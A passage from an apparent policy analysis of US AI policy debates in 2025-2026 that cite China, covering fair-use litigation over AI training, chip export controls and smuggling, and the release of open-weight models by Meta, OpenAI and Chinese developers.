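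Libraries and civil liberties groups also have practical reasons to support fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the American Council of the Blind have all supported it in the OpenAI case, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Researchers and search engines rely on the same doctrine, and a narrow ruling could hurt them too. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether China has an AI industry. If judges accept them, the companies don't need the argument from China. Otherwise, foreign competition gives little legal basis for finding the copying fair, though it might persuade Congress to change the law.

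### The Copyright Office and the White House

The US Copyright Office released a report on AI training in May 2025. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, the office said fair use depends on facts such as where the developer got the works, what the model is for and whether licences are available. Noncommercial research was more likely to qualify, while copying from pirate sources to produce competing material was unlikely to, especially where a developer could reasonably have bought a licence. The office also concluded that supporting both the technology and the creative industries would best serve American leadership in AI.

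Trump tried to fire the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, almost immediately. The timing suggests a connection with the report but doesn't prove one. She sued, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that keeps her in office while the case continues.

In his speech launching the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, Trump said that an AI programme can't succeed if it has to pay for every article or book it learns from, that such payments were "not doable", and that China was not making them. This was the same argument Lehane made. The Plan itself did not mention copyright, so the administration did not formally set out its position until its legislative framework of March 2026. There it said that training on copyrighted material does not break the law, but also suggested that Congress consider collective licensing.

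### The government's statement in the OpenAI case

On 1 September 2026 the administration did what Lehane had asked for and argued in court that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. The U.S. Department of Justice made the argument in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), addressed to Judge Sidney Stein, who is handling the *Times* case and many related ones in New York. A federal statute lets the department present the government's interests in any lawsuit. Lowenstein Sandler describes the filing as apparently the first time the federal government had intervened directly in a case about AI training.

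The department's main legal argument was that a court should judge each use of a work separately. Training copies whole works without showing them to anyone. A model's output can reach the public, but it usually doesn't resemble any particular work closely enough to infringe. The department therefore rejected Chhabria's theory that AI can harm authors by flooding the market, and accused him of treating training and output as a single use. It pointed out that Joan Didion taught herself to write by typing out Hemingway's stories and owed him nothing for her later books.

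Chhabria had already found comparisons between model training and human learning unconvincing in the Meta ruling, because a language model lets anyone produce far more competing works than a person who learns from books could write. The two sides disagree about whether this difference in scale matters in copyright law, and no appeals court has settled the question for language models.

The department argued from foreign competition mostly in the pages of its court filing that explain the government's interest in the case. It wrote that rules which hinder American AI "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered", but named no country and cited no evidence that such rules had helped anyone. In a footnote, it took no position on whether licensing would be feasible, but wrote that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation", whether or not it threatened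 the industry's existence. The department did not endorse Lehane's much stronger claim that the race would be over.

They also argued that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay for licences, leaving them with an oligopoly. This may be true, but it weakens the argument from competition with China. The largest companies build most of America's leading models, and if they can pay, they can keep training. Licensing would then mainly harm American start-ups and makers of free models. That is a reasonable concern about competition within the United States, but it would affect the contest with China only if those smaller developers were important to the American lead.

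### The cases still open

Four weeks later, on 29 September, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided the first appeal on AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had trained a legal search engine with questions based on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross lost, although it had told the court about the government's statement, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had used the material for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

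Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took the decision as a warning to companies like OpenAI. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours fair use, called the ruling a disservice to the doctrine. The ruling may have little effect on OpenAI, because Ross's product only retrieved passages from existing court opinions and generated no text, and judges in New York don't have to follow an appeals court in Philadelphia. But it shows that a court can treat AI training like any other copying, without favouring the defendant for being innovative.

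Outside groups have filed briefs on both sides of the New York litigation. In *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs*, Harfield (2026) counted 52 in late October, most of them supporting the copyright owners. She also writes for the Copyright Alliance, which argues in its own brief that a market for training licences already exists. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 submissions supporting it, including the government's. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. According to Rijo, it thinks training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't.

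AI companies keep facing new copyright lawsuits. Lee counted 44 pending cases against them in July 2025, and the *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) on his website, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 138 by the end of August 2026. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* adds eight more for that month. Anthropic is still defending a case over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge called its fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*.

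Stein's ruling could be expensive for OpenAI. Rijo reports that the publishers claim 10.8 million works. At the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, damages for all of them would be about $8 billion, and the maximum for wilful infringement is two hundred times higher. A court might count far fewer works or award nothing. But damages on that scale would hurt American companies more than the price of future licences would. They would also give Chinese competitors an advantage, since an American court would struggle to collect from a company in Hangzhou. Congress could prevent that by capping damages, without making all training free.

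## Selling chips and computing abroad

The companies that cited China wanted fewer restrictions from state laws and copyright, but they disagreed about chip exports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all told the government that America could lose its lead in AI. Anthropic argued for tighter rules on foreign sales, while the other three wanted to sell to more countries with fewer limits. The Trump administration has since dropped the main export rule, banned one Nvidia chip, allowed it again and approved a stronger one. By early December 2026, Congress was close to writing its own limits into law.

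### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still get them through other countries. The Biden administration responded with the Diffusion Rule, which covered nearly the whole world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

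The first tier was the United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan, which could buy as many chips as they wanted. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes made up the third tier and could buy almost none. Every other country was in the second tier, with a basic limit of about 50,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) or their equivalent through 2027. A country could raise its limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and companies with good security could apply for separate allowances.

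The rule also limited cloud companies, because customers can train models on rented chips just as they can on chips they own. An American cloud company that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

| | Rule of January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
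| Tier 1 | 18 allies, no limit | Add countries that commit to "democratic AI" and guard their chips | Keep |
| Tier 2 | Most countries, with national limits; orders below 1,700 H100s exempt | Only countries with a record of letting chips leak; no national limits | Exempt only smaller orders; let countries with strong security buy more |
| Tier 3 | China and others, almost no advanced chips | Keep, and perhaps restrict more types of chip | Keep, and restrict the H20 |

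### What Anthropic wanted to tighten

Anthropic's first request was for export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the legal limits on sales to China. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but more and slightly faster memory. A chip repeatedly reads a model's weights from memory as it generates text, so memory speed often matters more than computing speed for this task. Anthropic acknowledged that the H20 was worse than the H100 for a model's initial training.

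Anthropic also wanted a lower threshold for unreviewed orders. A buyer in a second-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and the chips did not count towards the country's limit. Anthropic said little about why this was dangerous, but thirty shell companies placing one such order each could import as many chips as the country's entire basic allowance. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of similar computing speed to train V3, the model R1 was built on, so two orders would have supplied more than enough.

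Anthropic's other two requests were about enforcement. The first was that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with China's military. The second was more money for BIS, which Google also wanted, although it disliked the rule. Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to about $235 million for 2026.

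Seven weeks after its March filing, Anthropic defended the whole rule in a letter to the Commerce Department, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The letter mentions China more than thirty times, compared with four in the filing. Anthropic wrote that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It urged the administration to keep the rule in force while considering changes, because Chinese companies would use any pause to stockpile chips. They had already ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in 2025 before the government restricted the chips.

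Anthropic also argued that limits on foreign chip purchases would help keep data centre construction in the United States, because chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for the world to build large data centres everywhere at once. It warned that without the limits, America could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. This argument would be a reason to limit Swiss purchases even if no Swiss buyer sent chips to China.

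### Why OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted a larger market

In OpenAI's filing, Lehane based his proposal on two terms from business planning. He defined the total addressable market, which is everyone who might buy a company's kind of product, as the whole world except China and its few allies. He defined the serviceable market, which is the part the company can realistically supply, as the countries that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails". He wanted the government to help as many countries as possible commit to those rails, and to judge export policy partly by how much of the world it won for American AI.

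The comparison leaves out the main risk of selling chips. An ordinary company gains from almost every new customer, but a chip sold to a careless buyer can end up in China. Lehane addressed this by reserving the second tier for countries with a history of failing to keep chips from reaching China. But a country has that history only after chips have leaked, and smugglers can move their shell companies to a country without one.

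He also wanted the United States to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. And he suggested that controls on China could extend to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training", meaning running finished models and training them with reinforcement learning. This describes the H20, though he did not name it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed much less about chip exports to China than about exports to other countries.

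Google objected that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", but gave no estimate of the cost. It supported the goal of protecting national security and promised a more detailed analysis by the May deadline for comments.

Microsoft objected more specifically that the rule would be a gift to China. Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a 'strategic misstep' in global AI race* (2025) reported Brad Smith's complaint that the limits applied even to friendly countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. He wrote that Beijing was already using the rule to tell these countries they could not rely on the United States.

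All of these positions fit the companies' businesses. Microsoft and Google wanted to keep their foreign cloud customers, and Microsoft also had a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the Emirates. OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies, so Lehane's category of countries committed to "democratic AI" would include them only if it were defined quite broadly. Anthropic buys computing instead of selling it, and limits on foreign buyers would leave more chips for American developers. Limits on China would also hold back companies that compete with Claude.

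But Anthropic's interests were mixed, because Google and Amazon, its largest investors at the time, both run cloud businesses that the rule would have constrained. In any case, the interests of the companies making these arguments don't affect whether a Swiss customer who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei.

### Denial and market share

Anthropic argues that denying chips to Chinese developers slows their progress, because they can train fewer and smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Microsoft and Nvidia argue that America loses market share when it refuses foreign customers. They say these customers will buy Chinese chips instead, the revenue will help Chinese chipmakers improve, and programmers will write software for those chips. They warn that much of the world could eventually run on Chinese technology.

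Much of the disagreement about exports comes from disagreement about how soon AI will become decisive. Export controls might both slow Chinese AI over three years and strengthen Chinese chipmakers over ten. Anthropic expected powerful AI by 2027 and thought a lead would allow time to make it safe, so it cared more about the next three years. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, has more reason to worry about who supplies the chips in 2035.

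One of the two accounts would be supported if the controls slowed the growth of Chinese developers' computing power and made their models worse. The other would be supported if refused customers bought Chinese chips, and if Chinese chipmakers grew faster than they would have with Beijing's subsidies alone. Resuming sales to China offers a further test, since customers should come back if American refusals drove them away.

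Anthropic's best figures on computing came from Epoch AI. Since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models about fivefold each year, and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates, the gap grows more than fourfold in three years. But the slowdown in China began about a year before the export controls of October 2022, so something else must have started it. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that Epoch had called at least one of the underlying estimates speculative.

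Anthropic also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had named the embargo on high-end chips as his company's main constraint. He said Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. His account is good evidence that the controls hurt, since they were meant to restrict companies like his. But the factor of four reflects less efficient training, which the embargo did not cause, although it makes a shortage of chips worse.

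Export controls have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. During 2024, when the United States had far more computing power, Chinese models came much closer to American ones on tests. The controls may still have kept Chinese companies from catching up completely, but nobody can observe how good their models would have been with unlimited chips.

The market-share argument was weak for countries outside China in 2025, because China had few chips to sell them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. By comparison, Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. A Malaysian official announced in May 2025 that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Microsoft's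 comparison with 5G fails because Huawei could supply 5G equipment in large quantities and at low prices, but could not yet do the same with AI chips.

That may change as Chinese production grows. Anthropic argued that Huawei was still well behind, since its newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's and only about 20% of the earlier Ascend 910B chips were free of defects. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate less efficient chips, but poor yields directly limit how many it can make. Controls on chipmaking tools are therefore important to the case for denying China chips. Withholding chips alone gives Huawei a captive market, but Huawei will struggle to supply it if the United States also withholds the machines needed to make them.

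### Repeal of the rule and the reversals on China

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. The same day, the department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. The warning was a step towards the bans Lehane had proposed.

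The administration then made deals with individual countries. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. Anthropic had asked for agreements of this kind in addition to national limits, but the administration adopted a version of them without the limits.

In April 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20 to China, as Anthropic had asked, by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence. The requirement worked as a ban and cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold inventory and purchase commitments. In July, after Huang had met Trump, the government said it would grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, a blunt version of the market-share argument.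 In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after selling $12 billion worth in 2024. Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed, in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS began considering licences case by case in January 2026. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

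Permission to sell did not restore Nvidia's sales in China, because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. This is the closest thing to a test of the market-share argument in China itself, and the result counts against the argument. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, well before the American controls, though Nvidia's defenders can argue, perhaps partly correctly, that years of controls taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers.

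Chinese AI companies still seem to prefer Nvidia. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November that they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad before Washington could stop them. The companies would have had little reason to hurry if Huawei's chips were an adequate substitute.

Export controls may also have increased programmers' interest in Chinese open-source models, a side effect that neither Anthropic nor Microsoft had stressed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers copied open-source language-model projects, usually to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The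 difference was largest around export controls. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power after the controls of 2022.

The increase amounts to about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and other events may have contributed to it, so Jin and colleagues claim only an association with the controls. Their study measures interest in software, so it can't show whether Huawei gained customers. But it suggests that Chinese developers adapted to scarce chips instead of simply falling behind, which makes withholding chips less effective over time.

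### Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic cited two smuggling cases in its April letter, in which couriers hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia responded publicly on 1 May 2025 that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggled electronics, and that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

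Both incidents happened, but some of Anthropic's examples were weak. The article it cited about the false pregnancy concerned Intel processors for ordinary computers. Anthropic also described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China through South Korea. Those chips averaged about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they were not the kind that train frontier models. Its most relevant case was in Singapore, where prosecutors were pursuing an alleged $390 million fraud involving servers that Anthropic described as bound for DeepSeek.

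Huang went further than his company had, saying in Taipei later that month that there was no evidence anyone was diverting AI chips. In June he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. In January 2026, after Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, Amodei compared selling such chips there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

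The two companies did business with each other throughout their dispute. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy large amounts of computing capacity running on Nvidia's chips. Neither changed its position on exports. This suggests that commercial interest explains less of the dispute than each company's critics tend to assume, though Nvidia had far more to gain from access to China than from any one customer.

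### Huang's testimony and the defence bill

Huang reversed his position on smuggling on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He had resigned in November after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, and returned less than two weeks later. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

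Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. So he already knew of the investigation when he said in Taipei, about a month before Nvidia stopped those sales, that there was no evidence of diversion. An investigation doesn't prove that anyone smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Still, Anthropic was right that smuggling was a serious problem, though some of its examples were poor.

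Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling on that scale makes denying China chips less effective. It also weakens the claim that customers refused American chips will buy Chinese ones, because these buyers paid extra and broke the law to get American chips.

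Huang still defended the market-share argument in his written statement, saying the United States does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also accepted that America should always get the most advanced chips first. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied against a bill to require something similar, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft had opposed limits on where it could put its own chips, but it supported this bill, according to press reports at the time.

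The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, also thought the United States was in a race it had to win, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Nvidia's. If advanced chips are reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Shortly before the hearing, he had agreed to let three export bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had already got one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

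Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes what the three would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The measure also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
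- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The ban on Blackwell chips would mainly stop Trump from changing his mind, as he had about the H20, since the administration was already not licensing their sale to China. The H200 would stay legal with a licence unless Congress objected. Tracking chips could have a larger effect, because it would let officials notice when chips in Singapore or Malaysia move. Nvidia has already said it will require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install its tracking software.

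None of the three would restore national limits for countries like Switzerland. Congress was moving towards Anthropic's position on China and smuggling while keeping most of what Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had won for other markets. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

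## Releasing open models

Meta told the government in March 2025 that the United States needed open-weight models to beat China, and asked it not to restrict them. Officials did not restrict the models. By late 2026, developers were nevertheless downloading Chinese open models far more often than American ones. Meta had also stopped releasing its best models and then partly changed its mind.

### Meta's argument before and after DeepSeek

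Most of Meta's filing is about open models. Platformer, which got a copy from the company, quotes Meta's claim that they are "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta mainly feared export controls, which it said would leave the world building on Chinese models and the authoritarian values in them.

There were no export controls on open models. The Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone could already download. Meta had more reason to worry about Congress, where Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban exports of AI technology to China. A company that posts weights on the internet can't keep them from Chinese users, so a strict version of that ban could have ended open releases.

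Meta had made much the same case in a March 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was considering whether to recommend limits on open models. Meta warned that limits would leave a vacuum for unnamed "other countries" to fill, with "no guarantee" that their models would reflect American values. It compared such limits to export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government had since rolled back.

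The comparison with encryption holds only if foreigners can get something about as good elsewhere, as they could in the 1990s. This was doubtful for open models in early 2024 and much more plausible after DeepSeek released R1, so R1 strengthened Meta's argument. NTIA had already sided with Meta in July 2024, when it recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them.

Meta also told NTIA that not every model should be open. It wrote that some might be too risky and that releasing others "might not make business sense" because training costs so much.

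Some groups that don't sell models shared Meta's concern about values. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all argued in their own filings that without good American alternatives, China could embed "authoritarian values" in the models that developing countries adopt. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, relied on other reasons. It argued in *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) that openness makes AI more efficient, more reliable to adopt and more secure.

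Lehane argued in OpenAI's filing that America needed both open and closed models so that developers abroad would build on American technology. OpenAI itself had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

### Whether a model carries its developer's values

Models reflect some of their developers' choices. DeepSeek's R1 usually refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or repeats the Communist Party's position. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models it tested.

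Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove censorship. Within a month of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on censored topics. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 of these topics, and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. In this respect an open Chinese model is less worrying than a closed one, whose users can't remove the censorship themselves.

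Most users won't retrain a model, though, and political bias in a model could affect them in ways that are hard to notice, even when they only ask it for code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the difference was probably an accidental result of R1's training.

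Meta was right that something besides technology comes with the weights, but how much it matters depends on the use. A Chinese model that sorts invoices for a Brazilian company is unlikely to spread authoritarianism, but the same model is a real problem for a school that uses it to teach history or a newspaper that uses it to summarise the news. Meta's argument would have been more convincing if it had focused on uses like these instead of the whole "global tech ecosystem".

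### Llama in China

American open models are also available to the Chinese military. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters did not show that the army had used ChatBIT.

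Meta replied that its licence prohibited military use and that the researchers had acted without permission. It also said one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Meta could say little else, because a developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights, and it had no realistic way to enforce its licence against a Chinese military institute. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the episode in its filing.

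Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. According to The Decoder, Scale AI wanted to use it to plan missions and find weaknesses in enemy defences, and Lockheed Martin had already built it into its AI system. Meta presented Llama as an answer to Chinese open models and credited its own success partly to the "democratic values" of the United States.

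Chinese companies probably gained more from Llama than the army did. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's basic design for its first model in 2023. DeepSeek trained two Llama models on R1's outputs and released them alongside R1. It's hard to say how much this helped Chinese companies, since Meta had published Llama's design and both DeepSeek and Alibaba could train large models from scratch. By 2026 Chinese developers had better open models than Llama and had less to learn from it.

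Meta had answered this objection in its 2024 comment by writing that closed models create "an illusion of security" because they can leak or be stolen. This is true of a badly guarded model, but a thief has to steal each new model separately, while publishing the weights gives them to everyone at once. If an American company published the country's best model, Chinese developers could immediately use it and build on it, and the United States would lose much of its seven- or eight-month lead.

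The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models that are good enough to be popular but are not the country's best. American companies have released models of roughly this kind.

### The Action Plan and OpenAI's open models

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House adopted much of Meta's reasoning. In the section on open models, reproduced in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S* (2025), the White House wrote that America needs "leading open models founded on American values", and that such models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

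The White House proposed modest measures. It wanted start-ups and academics to be able to rent computing power without signing long contracts, more researchers to have access to private companies' computing power and models, and small businesses to adopt open models. It did not offer to pay anyone to release an open model. The newsletter Interconnects, whose writer had helped draft the Allen Institute for AI's comment to OSTP, argued that there were few American open models largely because companies gained little business value from releasing them. If this was right, the obstacle Meta had asked the government to remove mattered less than the weak business case for releasing open models.

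On 5 August 2025, two weeks after the Plan, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that allows almost any use. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack made in the United States and "based on democratic values". OpenAI had announced the release in March, so the Plan did not prompt it. It may have been a response to DeepSeek. Less than two weeks after R1 came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

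### Meta's turn to closed models and back

Meta was moving away from open releases. A week after the Action Plan was published, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had met with "a middling reaction" from users. Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open.

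The first, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion weights and a permissive licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and it can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that the leading AI systems must "encode our values" and that the best way to ensure this is to distribute American systems widely.

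He also wanted more from the government than Meta had wanted in 2025. He asked for looser rules on training data and for protection of distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Six months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. Protecting distillation would help Meta catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would also help DeepSeek do so.

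Zuckerberg warned that any policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that day that Meta would release an open version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Meta took more than nine weeks to do so. The delay probably did little harm because customers could use the closed version in the meantime, but Meta evidently thought it was acceptable to wait a couple of months to get its own release right. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) pointed out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic as well as help it compete with Chinese developers.

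The essay is also inconsistent about values. Zuckerberg wanted American systems to encode American values, but he also wrote that an agent should share its user's goals and values, "not our company's". If agents take on their users' values, the developer's nationality matters much less. He could reply that letting people choose is itself an American value, and DeepSeek's censorship shows that not every developer allows it. But people can also adapt open Chinese models to their own values, as Perplexity did.

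Zuckerberg also didn't want the government to keep Chinese models out. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models*, he told the *Financial Times* in July 2026 that a ban would not be an effective solution. In the essay, he wrote that Americans would have worse AI if they could not use the best open models, wherever those came from. This is a reasonable view, but it suggests he doesn't think authoritarian values make Chinese models too dangerous to use.

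On 15 October Meta released the larger model as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that "many developers" can use it for free, under a licence with limited commercial terms. DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence with almost no conditions, which is a better way to get people worldwide to build on a model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta also kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

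These changes don't refute Meta's argument, because the company had asked for the freedom to release models and had said in 2024 that it might keep some closed for business reasons. But if Meta believed that American open models were essential to beating China, it had more reason to release its best models as Chinese ones improved, and in April 2026 it kept them closed instead.

Commercial reasons explain Meta's decisions better than competition with China, which was probably more a reason Meta gave for releasing models than a motive for doing so. Llama had disappointed users, and Meta was spending heavily on AI, forecasting up to $145 billion for 2026. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nolan adds that the return could give Meta a political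 argument for government support. Safety concerns, which Zuckerberg cited in 2025, may also have influenced Meta's decisions.

### The spread of Chinese open models

Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads from Hugging Face in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from a Hugging Face report cited in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Qwen's thirteenfold lead over Meta is too large to dismiss, although downloads are a crude measure of use. Automated systems can fetch the same model thousands of times, while a company that runs one model all year may download it once.

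The same newspaper reported on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. From 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens there and American models processed 19.0 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). The five most-used models were all Chinese.

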